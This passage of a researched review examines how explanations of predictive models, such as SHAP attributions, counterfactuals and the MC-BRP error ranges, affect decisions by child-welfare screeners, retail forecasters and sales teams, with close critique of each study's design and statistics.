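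Two of the 12 participants mentioned confusing information, including discrepancies between the report and the tool. The study itself may have caused some of these discrepancies, because to protect privacy the researchers changed the names in real descriptions and paired the descriptions with factor values from a program that generates artificial records.

The records were artificial, which also meant there was no true outcome to compare decisions with, so Zytek and colleagues didn't measure whether screeners decided well. No one in the test worked with the score alone. Screeners who thought a score was wrong still tended to disregard it completely, and the researchers saw no sign that they used the explanation to find the model's mistake and correct for it.

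### What screeners know and the model doesn't

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania has used a similar score since 2016. Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, spent about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors there. A call screener takes the call, searches public records, runs the model and makes a recommendation. A supervisor then decides. The score runs from 1 to 20 and was shown without an explanation. Supervisors must follow an override procedure to screen out a report that scores 18 or more.

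Staff regularly had information that the model didn't. In one case, the score seemed high mainly because the records included the child's father. The call screener knew he was in jail and had no contact with the child, so staff overrode the score. In another, the score was low, but the caller had described worrying behaviour by a visiting relative. The model had no information about the visit, and staff screened the report in. Call screeners also recognised "retaliation reports", in which separated parents keep reporting each other. Each new report can raise the score, even if the child is safe.

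Feature attribution would have helped with some of these cases more than others. A list showing that the father's record had raised the score would have confirmed the call screener's suspicion, and if it had shown a large contribution from earlier reports, she would have known how much to discount for the custody dispute. But no list of contributions would have included the visiting relative, just as Dana's list didn't include Norwood's new depot.

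Kawakami and colleagues don't report what happened to these children, so the overrides may have been mistakes. But they cite some reassuring evidence from an earlier statistical study of the same county, in which De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff could reliably detect and override erroneous scores.

The county told staff little about the model, fearing that they would adjust what they entered to get the score they wanted. Staff investigated anyway. They bet on what a score would be, and ran the model with and without a family member to see how the score changed. Much of what they worked out was right, but they wrongly believed that more people on a report always meant a higher score. Additional parents and alleged perpetrators do raise the score, but additional children lower it. A screener who believed this theory might discount a large family's high score for a mistaken reason.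 The secrecy also failed to stop staff from adjusting what they entered, since one worker described holding back when entering types of allegation that might raise the score unfairly.

They asked for much the same things as the Colorado screeners: the three most influential factors, how much each person on the report had contributed to the score, and a way to remove something and see the new score. One also wondered whether dead relatives counted toward the score.

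An internal analytics team discussed the number of overrides at monthly meetings, and some staff said they sometimes followed a high score against their own judgement to avoid attention. Overriding also meant writing a justification, which they found tedious and thought nobody used. Counting how often they followed the score would therefore overestimate how much they trusted it. Even if an explanation convinced them that a score was wrong, they might still follow it.

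Staff also disagreed with the score because they mostly want to know whether the child is safe now, and the score predicts a longer-term outcome. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Predictive Risk Algorithms* (2024) describes it as the probability of safety problems so serious that a judge will order the child's removal within two years of the report. One supervisor complained about high scores for teenagers reported only for missing school. Both the supervisor and the score could be right, because a 15-year-old may be in no danger this week and still have a high chance of removal over two years. Listing the reasons for the score would not settle such a disagreement unless the display also made clear what the score predicts.

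Despite all this, the score seems to have done some good even without explanations. In a paper accepted in 2026, Rittenhouse reports that introducing the score reduced the disparities between Black and White children in screening decisions and removals, and apparently improved the welfare of both groups. The county's rules about high scores may account for part of this. Still, an explanation for these screeners would have to improve on the results of the score alone.

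### Six questions and what answers them

Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, treat an explanation as an answer to a question. They listed the questions that existing explanation methods can answer, added some about a model's data, output and performance, and took the list to 20 designers and other practitioners working on AI products at IBM. The practitioners recalled 170 questions from users, and the list covered 124 of them. The researchers set aside another 22 that concerned only a particular product and used the remaining 24 to extend the list, for example with questions about how a system changes over time. A product team can use the resulting question bank as a checklist.

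The designers often ranked "why this prediction?" as the most important question. They repeatedly ranked questions about the model's performance at the bottom, which surprised Liao and colleagues, partly because they thought users couldn't do much with an accuracy figure. The designers recalled only three questions about what would change a prediction, perhaps because few products could answer such questions. These rankings are second-hand because the researchers interviewed designers rather than users, and all the designers worked for one company.

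A later paper, *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (Liao, Pribić and colleagues, 2021), matches the questions with explanation methods. It lists SHAP and LIME only under "why". The researchers also asked nine doctors and research nurses what they would want to know about a model that predicts events such as unplanned hospital stays, and got about six questions from each. One participant asked whether she could adjust the patient's care. The researchers classed this as a question about how to get a different prediction, for which their guide suggests counterfactuals. But a counterfactual would show her which changes to the inputs would lower the predicted risk, and she wanted to know which treatment would help the patient.

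The following table puts the questions from these studies into six groups. The examples are a screener's.

| What the user asks | Example | What feature attribution supplies | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why this score? | Why is it 19 when the report sounds minor? | Each feature's share of the score | The attribution, if she can understand the features |
| Is the input data right? | Does it think the father lives there? | The values used, if the display prints them | The source and date of each value, and a way to correct it |
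| What does the model not know? | Does it know about the visiting relative? | Nothing directly; a full list lets her look for gaps | A plain list of what the model does and doesn't take into account |
| How often is it right on cases like this? | Are high scores reliable in custody disputes? | Nothing | Outcomes of similar past cases |
| What would change it? | What would it be without the father's record? | A rough idea, for a simple model | A counterfactual, or a tool for trying out changes |
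| What should I do? | Should we investigate, or offer the family help? | Nothing | Evidence on what each action achieves, and the agency's rules |

Attribution fully answers only "why" questions, and Liao and colleagues found that even those answers can be unsatisfying. People usually ask why when a prediction surprises them, and they want to know why the model didn't give the answer they expected. One designer worked on a tool that predicted clothing sales. When the tool predicted that a pair of trousers wouldn't sell, LIME would point to the boot cut, but she wanted to know whether a skinny cut would have sold better.

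The question about similar cases may be the most useful to a screener deciding whether to overrule the score, but it is hard to answer. Sibyl's Factor Distributions page gave the removal rate for all past children with the same score, but a report from a custody dispute may differ from the average case with that score. The more closely the county matches past cases to the present one, the fewer cases it can count. The removal rate may also miss children who were unsafe, because a removal usually follows an investigation. If screeners dismissed most past reports from custody disputes, few of those children will have been removed, whether or not they were safe.

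### Features that people can read

To check a reason, a screener has to know what the feature means, compare its value with the case, and judge whether it should raise or lower the risk. She can't do this if she doesn't know what the feature means, even when the attribution is perfectly faithful to the model.

Zytek and colleagues' model recorded a child's age both as a number and as a set of yes-or-no features, one for each age band. Data scientists often split a category in this way, which they call one-hot encoding, because it lets a linear model give each band its own weight. Here is an invented example with three bands and a child under 1:

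| Feature | Share of all reported children | Weight | Contribution for this child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child is under 1 | 10% | +6 | 6 × (1 − 0.1) = +5.4 |
| Child is between 1 and 3 | 20% | +3 | 3 × (0 − 0.2) = −0.6 |
| Child is 4 or older | 70% | 0 | 0 |

The second row is correct. Being aged 1 to 3 adds 3 points, and a fifth of children are in that band, so the band adds 0.6 points to the average score. This child isn't in the band, so the explanation subtracts those 0.6 points. But a screener would see "Child is between 1 and 3: False" listed as a protective factor for a baby, and would reasonably think the model was wrong. In Sibyl's Sandbox, a user could also change a child's age in years without changing the age band, so that the two contradict each other.

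The researchers solved this by combining the related features into one and adding up their contributions. In the example, the screener would read "Child is under 1: +4.8", which she can check against the report and her own experience. She loses no information she needs, and the contributions still sum to the score. The researchers also replaced "Child has siblings: False" with "Child does not have siblings", and showed only the ten largest factors unless the user asked for more. Many small hidden factors can add up to a large contribution, so a final line giving their total would help.

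Some features remain confusing however they are worded. One screener saw that missing dates of birth for both parents had lowered a score substantially, and couldn't imagine why that would protect a child. Perhaps the agency lacks dates of birth mostly for families it has had little contact with, and such families have fewer removals. If so, the model has learned a pattern in the agency's records that may predict removals well but isn't a reason a screener can weigh. She can confirm that the dates are missing, but she can't judge whether that should lower the score.

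Hiding the feature from screeners would not stop the score from depending on it. It is better to deal with such features before training the model, by asking screeners which ones they could interpret and testing how much accuracy the model loses without the others. Zytek and colleagues used one of the simplest kinds of model, and it still confused people. They conclude that readable features may matter more to users than a simple model.

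### Rating whether an explanation leads to action

Attribution has nothing to say about what to do, so researchers have looked for explanations that do, and for ways to compare them. Singh, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *An Actionability Assessment Tool for Explainable AI*, call an explanation actionable if people can use it to identify actions that would change a decision. They collected 22 questions from existing questionnaires on subjects such as patient education and security advice, and reduced them to seven statements for users to rate:

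1. The information is clear and easy to understand.
2. It helps me understand the reasons for the decision.
3. It is relevant to my personal circumstances.
4. It is socially appropriate.
5. It lets me identify and correct misunderstandings of my situation.
6. It lets me identify at least one feasible action towards the outcome I want.
7. It lets me break any action down into explicit steps.

To test the questionnaire, they showed 165 online workers invented cases about loans and about employees who might resign. The explanations were counterfactuals, prototypes (descriptions of a typical case with a given outcome) or directives (recommended actions that would bring about the change in a counterfactual). About half of the participants saw pairs of explanations and chose the more actionable one, preferring directives to counterfactuals and counterfactuals to prototypes. The others rated explanations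 with the questionnaire. Their ratings of prototypes and directives differed on most of the statements, but their ratings of counterfactuals and directives differed mainly on the last one, about explicit steps.

So the questionnaire can detect large differences, and a company could use it to reject an explanation that gives staff no idea what to do. Singh and colleagues point out that it measures only perceived actionability, since nobody in the study took any action. They didn't test feature attribution.

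None of the seven statements covers whether the action would work. One questionnaire that Singh and colleagues drew on, used to judge management research, required evidence of cause and effect, but their final list omits that requirement. Suppose an explanation tells a manager to cut an employee's overtime, in clear steps that suit the situation. It could get top marks on all seven statements even if the employee is leaving because of her colleagues.

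The definition also fits a loan applicant, who wants to change a decision, better than a screener, who has to make one. The resignation cases are closer to the screener's situation, because participants played the employee's supervisor and had to act on a prediction about somebody else. In those cases, the ratings for personal relevance and social appropriateness didn't differ significantly between the three kinds of explanation. A version for screeners would need different statements, perhaps including "The information helps me decide whether to follow the score".

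### Asking the model questions

Developers can let users ask their own questions instead of guessing them. In *Explainability Assistant*, Krjutškov, Barbu and colleagues (2026) built a chat system for this purpose. The user types a question, and a language model selects from 20 functions, such as calculating SHAP values, finding a counterfactual or trying out a change. The system runs the selected functions on the predictive model and presents the results in the chat. It also shows what it is about to do, so the user can catch a misinterpreted question. With the best of four language models, the system selected exactly the right functions for 94% of 100 test requests in one set and 93% in another.

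The researchers compared the chat with a conventional dashboard that had tabs and sliders. Both used the same model, which predicted an office building's hourly electricity use from the indoor temperature, the outdoor temperature and past consumption. Three energy specialists, with 10 to 20 years' experience, answered five questions with the dashboard and then five similar ones with the chat. In total, they got 14 of 15 answers right with the dashboard (93%) and all 15 right with the chat.

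All three participants gave the chat the top rating of 5 for both ease of use and wanting to use such a tool again. They rated the dashboard between 2 and 5 for ease of use and between 2 and 4 for future use. But everyone used the dashboard first, so they already knew the model and the kind of question to expect when they started the chat. Krjutškov and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the chat's results. The usual remedy is to have half of the participants start with each tool, which requires more than three people.

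The questions would still be a problem with a larger sample and a balanced order. Participants had to give the prediction in a given case, the feature that contributed most, the new prediction at an indoor temperature of 20 degrees, the size of the error, and another example of how a prediction can change. Someone who can find the right number on the screen can answer nearly all of these without knowing anything about energy. The researchers say their design emphasised appropriate reliance, but none of the questions required participants to decide whether to accept a prediction. They also interpret the specialists' more moderate ratings for trust in the chat, from 3 to 5, as healthy caution. Without decisions to compare them with, those ratings could equally reflect too much trust or too little.

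A chat of this kind would suit the screeners in Allegheny County who wanted to take a relative out of the calculation and see the new score, because they could ask in a sentence instead of running the model twice. They could not learn about the visiting relative from the chat. In the Colorado county, where a team spends only five to ten minutes on a report, screeners might not have time to ask. To find out whether the chat improved decisions, researchers would have to include some clearly wrong scores and see whether screeners with the chat overruled more of those without also overruling more of the correct ones.

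## Retail forecasters: understanding an error without trusting the model more

Retail forecasters find out whether a prediction was wrong within weeks, when the sales figures arrive, whereas child-welfare screeners may never learn whether a score was wrong. *Contrastive Explanations for Large Errors in Retail Forecasting Predictions* (Lucic, Haned and de Rijke, 2019) tested whether explaining a model's worst errors would make people more willing to use it.

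They worked with Ahold Delhaize, a large retailer in the Netherlands, where Haned was employed. The company forecast sales with simple methods that extrapolate from past figures. It was interested in more complex models, but analysts and their superiors were reluctant to adopt one whose workings they couldn't see, even if it performed better. The model in the study combined many decision trees to predict a store's monthly sales from 45 features, such as advertising costs, staff hours and floor area. It accounted for 96% of the variation in sales, though much of that is probably the difference between big and small stores, which a simple model would also capture.

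### How the method explains an error

Lucic and colleagues first tried LIME, but it picked out nearly the same features whether a forecast was good or bad. Advertising costs, for example, appeared among the top five features about equally often in both cases (18.8% and 18.7%). Staff at the retailer who were shown LIME explanations couldn't make sense of questions about errors.

They therefore developed their own method, Monte Carlo Bounds for Reasonable Predictions (MC-BRP). It assumes that large errors happen when a store's features have unusual values. It runs many trials with random inputs (the "Monte Carlo" part) to find values that would have produced a reasonable forecast.

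Take an invented store, Eastgate. The model forecast sales of €1,000,000 last month, and the store sold €800,000 worth of goods. The program first decides whether an error of €200,000 counts as large. It sorts all the model's errors by size and finds the first quartile, Q1, which a quarter of the errors fall below, and the third quartile, Q3, which three-quarters fall below. An error is large if it is greater than

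Q3 + 1.5 × (Q3 − Q1)

If Q1 is €20,000 and Q3 is €60,000, the threshold is 60,000 + 1.5 × 40,000 = €120,000, so Eastgate's error is large.

The program then uses LIME to find the five features that mattered most to this forecast. Suppose one is the total hours in staff contracts, which is 9,000 for Eastgate. A similar quartile rule, applied to cases with reasonable forecasts, gives the span of ordinary values, say 3,000 to 8,000 hours. The program draws random values from that span, puts each into Eastgate's record in place of the real one, and runs the model again. It keeps the trials in which the new forecast comes within €120,000 of the actual sales. Lucic and colleagues ran 10,000 trials per feature, but six are enough to show the idea, if the model adds €50 for every contract hour:

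| Contract hours tried | New forecast | Distance from actual sales | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | €700,000 | €100,000 | Yes |
| 4,000 | €750,000 | €50,000 | Yes |
| 5,000 | €800,000 | €0 | Yes |
| 6,000 | €850,000 | €50,000 | Yes |
| 7,000 | €900,000 | €100,000 | Yes |
| 8,000 | €950,000 | €150,000 | No |

The "reasonable range" is the mean of the kept values plus or minus one standard deviation. Here the mean is 5,000 and the standard deviation about 1,400, so the range is 3,600 to 6,400 hours. The program also calculates the correlation between the hours it tried and the resulting forecasts, and reports its direction as a trend, in this case that sales increase as contract hours increase.

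An analyst sees a table with the value, range and trend for each of the five features. In Lucic and colleagues' example, the store has a headcount of 226 against a range of 95 to 153, and a floor area of about 2,014 against a range of 972 to 1,725. The other three features are also above their ranges. Since all five trends point upwards, the analyst can work out that the forecast was too high. All five values may be high because the store is very big, so the rows may not be five separate reasons for the error.

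### Reading the range

The range shows which inputs would have led the model to the right answer, so an analyst can use it to look for a bad input. She might discover, for example, that Eastgate's 9,000 hours include staff on loan to another branch. The range is not advice about the store, because in every trial the program compares the new forecast with the €800,000 that Eastgate actually sold. If staff had really worked only 5,000 hours, the store might have sold less.

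The analyst also can't use the method when she most needs it, because the calculation requires the actual sales. *Explaining Predictions from Machine Learning Models* (Lučić, 2022), the doctoral thesis that restates the study, states that the method explains errors in hindsight. An analyst deciding in May whether to accept the forecast for June can only apply what she has learned from the model's earlier errors.

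Even then, unusual values are a weak sign of a large error. The researchers found that all five features were outside their ranges in 48% of the forecasts with large errors, but also in 24% of the reasonable ones. Only 4% of forecasts had large errors. In 10,000 forecasts, all five features would therefore be out of range in 192 of the 400 with large errors and in 2,304 of the 9,600 reasonable ones. An analyst who rejected all of these forecasts would be right about 8% of the time.

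One cause of these false alarms is that the range is too narrow. In the Eastgate trials, 3,000 and 7,000 hours both gave acceptable forecasts, but both fall outside the range of 3,600 to 6,400 hours.

### The experiment

The thesis reports results for 75 people, of whom 44 saw MC-BRP explanations and 31 saw none. A little over half of each group were practitioners from the retailer, including data scientists, human-resources strategists and senior executives. The others were researchers from the University of Amsterdam, whom Lučić included because they might one day work in such a company.

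All participants took a short tutorial on predictive models, then saw a graph of predicted against actual sales and a chart showing that 4% of forecasts had large errors. They rated four statements about the model, worked through some examples, and rated the same statements again.

The people given explanations had three tasks. In the first two, they saw a store's features and the explanation and had to say whether the forecast would have a large error. In the third, they knew the error was large and had to say how the inputs should change to make the forecast reasonable.

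| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Would the first forecast have a large error? | 84.1% |
| Would the second forecast have a large error? | 84.1% |
| How should the inputs change? | 75.0% |
| Average | 81.1% |

The thesis's conclusion instead gives 84.5% and 76.2%, which are the figures from the 2019 paper, when the explanation group had 42 people.

Guessing would get half of the yes-or-no questions right, so the scores show that most people could read the table. They are weaker evidence that people could spot errors at work, because everyone judged the same examples and the explanations already contained information from the actual sales. Lučić takes the third result as evidence that the explanations are actionable, but the task only tested whether participants knew how to change the model's output. To answer, they had to see that a value was too high and that the trend pointed upwards.

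The control group had no explanations, so it could not do these tasks. Its members saw the features and the size of the error, and said whether they had enough information to tell why the error occurred. A stronger comparison would also have given them each feature's usual range across all stores. They could then have guessed that stores with unusual values get bad forecasts, and the researchers would have learned whether MC-BRP's ranges are better than these general ones.

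The second round of ratings gave the main result. The χ² statistic measures how far two groups' answers differ from those expected if both groups answered alike.

| Statement | With explanations against without | Practitioners against researchers, both with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| I understand why the model makes large errors | More agreement with explanations (χ² = 18.2) | No significant difference |
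| I would support using the model for forecasting | No significant difference | More researchers agreed (χ² = 7.94) |
| I trust the model | No significant difference | More researchers agreed (χ² = 5.98) |
| The model's outputs are mostly reasonable | No significant difference | More practitioners disagreed (χ² = 6.86) |

The explanations made people feel that they understood the errors, and this held for practitioners and researchers separately. But part of the difference may arise because the group without explanations was asked whether they had enough information to explain an error. People who had just noticed that they didn't would probably rate their understanding low.

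The lack of an effect on trust is also less certain than it sounds. With groups of 44 and 31 people, and about half of people agreeing with a statement, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 33 percentage points, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. It would probably have missed a rise in trust from 50% to 65%, which would matter a great deal to a company trying to introduce a model. Lučić also recruited the explanation group before the other group instead of assigning people at random. The two groups' first ratings didn't differ significantly, which is somewhat reassuring.

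### Practitioners and researchers

Most of the practitioners who saw explanations were neutral about trusting the model, while a larger share of the researchers trusted it. Researchers were also more willing to see it used. Most people in both groups thought its outputs were mostly reasonable, but more practitioners than researchers disagreed.

These comparisons involve only about 23 practitioners and 21 researchers. The difference in trust is of borderline significance, since a χ² of 5.98 gives a p-value of almost exactly 0.05 if Lučić sorted the answers into agree, neutral and disagree, as her description suggests. The comparisons also don't show that practitioners responded differently to the explanations, because practitioners may have been more sceptical than researchers from the start.

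Still, it makes sense that the retailer's analysts viewed the model less favourably than the university researchers did. A researcher looking at the graph sees a model that fits well, while an analyst may think of the store that runs out of milk, or of the manager who will ask her why. A company that tested its explanations on university researchers would have got a more favourable view of the model than its own staff held. Asking only about understanding would not have revealed this, because the two groups gave similar answers to that question.

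### Is unchanged trust a failure?

The explanations did not meet the retailer's goal of getting analysts to accept better models, since they produced no detectable increase in support for using one.

It was a hard test, though, because both groups had been looking at the model's errors. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people who see an algorithm make mistakes become less willing to use it, even if they have also seen it beat a human forecaster. Lucic and colleagues contrast their own result with this finding, but Dietvorst and colleagues studied the effect of seeing errors, whereas everyone at Ahold Delhaize saw errors and only some got reasons for them. The Ahold Delhaize study therefore cannot show whether seeing the errors had lowered trust.

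Learning why a model makes errors can restore people's trust in it, sometimes without good reason. In experiments reported in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, students looked for a camouflaged soldier in pictures of terrain with help from an automated aid. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless they had learned why the aid might err. Knowing why increased their trust and reliance, even when this was unwarranted. An explanation that led people to excuse a bad model's errors would have looked like a success on Lučić's questionnaire.

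A good explanation should change which forecasts people trust. Suppose an analyst handles 75 ordinary stores and 25 unusual ones, and initially rates her trust in every forecast at 60 out of 100. She then learns that the model tends to fail on unusual stores, so she raises her trust to 70 for the ordinary stores and lowers it to 30 for the others. Her average trust is still (75 × 70 + 25 × 30) / 100 = 60, and she would give the same answer to "I trust this model" as before, but she now has a much better idea of which forecasts to question. The study doesn't show that participants did this, but its questionnaire couldn't have detected it.

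Overall trust can also stay the same when some people's trust rises and others' falls. *Keeping Designers in the Loop* (2019) tested displays of the trade-offs in an algorithm's predictions. The displays significantly improved comprehension, and afterwards 22.3% of participants trusted the algorithm more and 25.1% trusted it less. Lučić asked everyone the same questions twice, so counting the people whose answers changed in each direction would show whether something similar happened at the retailer.

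In other studies, explanations have more often come with higher trust. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), trust ratings rose whether people got explanations as pictures, rules or plain language. But in *Code-Grounded Agentic Explanations for Static Analysis Vulnerability Findings* (2026), a study of software security, explanations helped without raising trust, as they did in Lučić's study. They pointed to the relevant lines of code, which made warnings easier to act on. Two participants said the annotations made the work easier but didn't make the verdict more believable. That seems reasonable, since knowing where to look is useful even to someone who intends to check everything.

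### What forecasters do with the forecast

Lučić measured trust but not reliance, which for a retail forecaster mostly means deciding whether to adjust the model's number before signing it off.

Feddersen's *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) measured such adjustments among online workers rather than a retailer's own analysts. The 230 participants included in the analysis had management or sales jobs, or were students who wanted one. Each reviewed 14-day sales forecasts for three Walmart food products and could change them. One group saw only the forecast. Another also saw the parts that the model adds together. For Memorial Day 2016, the model started from a general level of 72 units, subtracted 28.4 for the time of year and 16.5 because it was a Monday, and added 43.1 for the holiday, which makes about 70. A third group could both see and adjust these parts.

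| What participants got | Forecasts they changed | Their error relative to the model's | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast only | 86% | 1.07 | 5.13 |
| Forecast and its parts | 78% | 1.05 | 4.74 |
| Forecast with adjustable parts | 62% | 1.08 | 4.31 |

An error ratio above 1 means people made the forecast worse, as all three groups did on average. The differences in error between the groups were not significant, but seeing the parts reduced the total size of people's changes. The group with adjustable parts reported the poorest understanding of the model. The group with no explanation was the most satisfied and made the most changes. They may simply have enjoyed being in control.

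These participants knew nothing about the products beyond the sales history, so they had little to add to the forecasts. They also earned a bonus for improving a forecast and lost nothing by making it worse, which encouraged them to make changes. A working forecaster may know about a supply shortage or a promotion that the model has missed. The list of parts could also help her avoid correcting for something the model already includes, which forecasting researchers call double counting. For example, seeing that the model had already added 43.1 units for Memorial Day could stop her from adding another 40, whether or not it made her trust the model.

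### Agreeing with a designer's instinct

Users at a fashion house in India liked their explanations much more. *Explainable AI based Interventions for Pre-season Decision Making in Fashion Retail* (Sajja, Manglik and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that IBM researchers built for the company's designers and its buyers, who choose which designs to sell. The model forecasts a product's sell-through rate, the share of its stock that sells in the first four weeks. New designs have no sales history, so the model uses features such as colour, neckline and price.

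The system provides SHAP contributions, a what-if tool for changing a feature and seeing the new forecast, and pictures of similar products from past seasons with their sales. Three designers and three buyers assessed it on 100 randomly chosen products. They rated SHAP and the what-if tool from 1 (complete disagreement) to 5 (complete agreement), and rated the similar products for usefulness. SHAP consistently scored higher than the what-if tool, and participants generally found the similar products useful, especially for jeans. In discussions, designers described the system as a way to validate their gut instinct about a product.

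The ratings measure plausibility. Rating 100 products may produce hundreds of ratings, but they are the opinions of only six people. They are probably most useful for finding disagreements. If designers repeatedly reject the model's reasons for one type of dress, either the model or the designers have learned something wrong, and it is worth finding out which.

Verifying an explanation requires evidence that could have contradicted it, and a designer's instinct isn't independent enough to provide that. Suppose few people bought yellow dresses last summer because the stores hung them at the back. The designer concludes that yellow doesn't sell. The model has no feature for where a dress hung, so it learns the same thing from the same sales. This year SHAP shows that yellow lowered the forecast, and the designer gives the explanation a 5, but the designer and the model are both wrong about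 yellow. This kind of error could easily occur, since the designers themselves complained that the model didn't account for rack arrangement.

Sajja and colleagues make a similar mistake when they note that their counterfactuals agree with SHAP. The model gave one sleeveless dress a forecast of 21.7%, slightly below the average of 23.1%, and SHAP attributed this partly to its colour. The counterfactual changed the colour, made the dress longer and replaced the round neckline with straps, which raised the forecast to 60.6%. Both methods identified colour as a factor, but they were describing the same model. Nobody had made the new dress, so there were no sales to check the higher forecast against.

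The buyers' habit of comparing a forecast with actual sales of similar products comes closer to verification, because it can expose a forecast that is far too high or too low. The check is only partial, because the model may have been trained on those sales and the buyer decides which products count as similar.

The fashion house also judges designers by their hit rate, the share of their designs that buyers accept. Sajja and colleagues treat hit rate as an important measure of the system's performance. But if designers and buyers consult the same forecast, they will agree more often whether or not the forecast is accurate.

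With little extra work, the survey could have tested whether the model was more accurate when designers agreed with its explanations. Some of the 100 products came from past seasons, so the company already knew how well they had sold. Using only products that the model hadn't seen in training, the researchers could have compared its errors on those whose explanations got a 4 or 5 with its errors on those that got a 1 or 2. If the errors were smaller where designers agreed, their instinct would be a useful guide to which forecasts to accept. If there was no difference, designers would have no good reason to feel reassured by a familiar explanation.

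## Sales and stock-allocation teams free to overrule the model

When staff can overrule a model, it improves decisions only if they overrule it in the right cases. At one company, a sales team revised its forecasts after seeing a model's predictions and explanations, and the forecasts became far more accurate. At another, staff who send stock to shops were more likely to overrule an algorithm they could understand than one they couldn't, and sales suffered. The results conflict less than they seem to, because the sales team was mostly correcting its own first guesses, while the stock team was correcting the algorithm.

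### How a sales team helped build its model

*Organizational Learning Supported by Machine Learning Models Coupled with General Explanation Methods* (Bohanec, Robnik-Šikonja and Kljajić Borštnar, 2017) describes a project with a company that sells to other businesses. Its managers and sellers used their own judgement to forecast which open deals they would win, and were too optimistic. The researchers wanted a model that staff would accept, so they developed it with the staff, an approach called action design research.

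The company's customer database contained little information that predicted sales, so a joint team of researchers and users picked 23 attributes from a longer list in earlier studies, and the company added them to the database. These attributes include how much authority the customer's contact has, whether there are competitors, and which seller is handling the deal. The team then repeatedly built models, examined the predictions and corrected the data. A larger group of users saw the result at a workshop and found more errors, so the team repeated the process.

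The final data covered 448 past deals, of which the company had won 51%. The best of five methods, a random forest (which combines the predictions of many decision trees), classified 78.2% of test deals correctly. Naive Bayes, which the researchers count among the simple, interpretable methods, reached 77.7%. The company could probably have used the simpler model with almost no loss of accuracy, but the researchers chose the random forest and added explanations.

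They used two attribution methods, EXPLAIN and IME. EXPLAIN changes one attribute at a time and records how the prediction changes. This is fast, but it fails when either of two attributes would be enough to produce the prediction. Suppose a deal is likely to succeed if the contact has high authority or the customer has confirmed a budget. If both are true, changing one alone makes no difference, so EXPLAIN credits neither. IME is slower, but it tests groups of attributes together, much as SHAP does, and can divide the credit between them. Both methods produce a chart with bars to the right for attributes that favour a sale and to the left for those that count against it. Sellers could therefore see the direction of each effect, which LinkedIn's sentences left out.

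Sellers could also change an attribute and see the new prediction. Bohanec, Kljajić Borštnar and Robnik-Šikonja (2017), in *Explaining machine learning models in sales predictions*, consider it a significant advantage that a company can use this what-if analysis to evaluate sellers' actions. In a made-up example from the later paper, replacing a seller called RZ with one called AM raises a deal's chance of success from 49% to 85%.

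That result has the same weakness as LinkedIn's uplift estimates, because managers don't usually assign sellers at random. If AM tends to get customers who are already keen, part of the 36-point difference is due to those customers, and assigning AM to a new deal would not reproduce it. The researchers also ran a what-if analysis on the company's real data to predict the effect of getting a customer to confirm its budget. It has the same problem, since customers may confirm a budget because they have already decided to buy.

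### Sixteen months of forecasts

The company used the model from March 2016 to June 2017. At the start of each month, managers and sellers recorded which deals they expected to complete successfully that month. An external consultant, one of the researchers, then ran the model, studied its predictions and explanations, and made his own forecast. He sent all three to the company, and the sellers could revise their first forecast. At the end of the month, they compared all the forecasts with what had happened.

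The researchers describe one month in detail:

| Forecast for March 2017 | Correct |
|---|---|
| The company's first forecast | 17% |
| The consultant's forecast, using the model and its explanations | 43% |
| The company's revised forecast | 65% |

The revised forecasts also beat the consultant's in most other months, although the sellers took some time to get used to the process. Bohanec and colleagues don't report how many people were in the team or how many deals the team forecast. If all three forecasts for March covered the same deals, the smallest number that fits the percentages is 23, with 4, 10 and 15 forecast correctly. With 23 deals, the sellers would have beaten the consultant by five in a single month, which is weak evidence that they were better, but the rise from 4 to 15 is harder to explain by chance.

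Many deals were neither won nor lost by the end of the month because the customer had put off the decision. The model had learned only to separate won deals from lost ones, so it could not predict these delays, which the researchers call slippages. When its forecast led sellers to look at a deal again, they could sometimes tell that the customer would need more time. The researchers suggest, plausibly, that the sellers beat the consultant because they knew the circumstances of each deal better.

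### Was it the explanations?

The slippages also make the improvement harder to interpret, because sellers could improve their forecasts by rechecking the timing of their deals, without a model or an explanation. Suppose the company expects to win all 20 of its open deals this month, but it wins 4, loses 4, and 12 slip. Its forecast is 20% correct. Now suppose the manager had first asked, "Are you sure about the timing?", and the sellers had correctly moved ten of the deals to a later month and changed nothing else. If a correctly predicted delay counts as a success, 14 of the 20 forecasts would have been right, or 70%.

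The researchers don't say how they scored a slipped deal, so the example may not match their calculation. But any method that makes people less optimistic could greatly improve a first forecast that is only 17% correct.

Before revising their first forecast, the sellers saw the model's prediction, its explanation and the consultant's opinion. They also thought about each deal again, and may have heard from some customers in the meantime. No group of sellers or deals received only some of these, so the study can't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the prediction. The consultant's 43% suggests that the model's output was useful, since he beat the company's first forecast despite knowing less about the customers. But he also had both the predictions and the explanations, and an outsider has less reason to be optimistic about somebody else's deals.

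The study also cannot rule out practice as a cause, because the sellers went through the process every month. However, only 17% of their first forecasts were right in March 2017, a year after the trial began, which is some evidence that practice was not the main cause. This also counts against the researchers' conclusion that the explanations produced double-loop learning, in which people change the assumption behind a mistake as well as correcting the mistake. If the sellers had given up their optimistic assumptions, their first forecasts should have improved. The team seems to have stayed optimistic but learned to correct for it each month. Sellers may also have had other reasons to start high, such as showing their managers that they were ambitious.

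Bohanec's company, Salvirt, funded the research. That is another reason to want a comparison group, though it doesn't invalidate the result. The company could easily have created one by sending back the model's prediction alone for a random half of each month's deals, and the prediction with its explanation for the rest. For a few deals, it could have asked the sellers to reconsider without sending them a prediction or an explanation.

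### Employment counsellors with and without reasons

*Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (2022) reports a field experiment at a European public employment agency, where counsellors rate each newly registered person's risk of staying unemployed for a year or more as low, medium or high. From October 2019 to June 2020, counsellors analysed the risk themselves and then saw a model's rating. The treatment group also saw the six features that had contributed most to that rating, according to SHAP.

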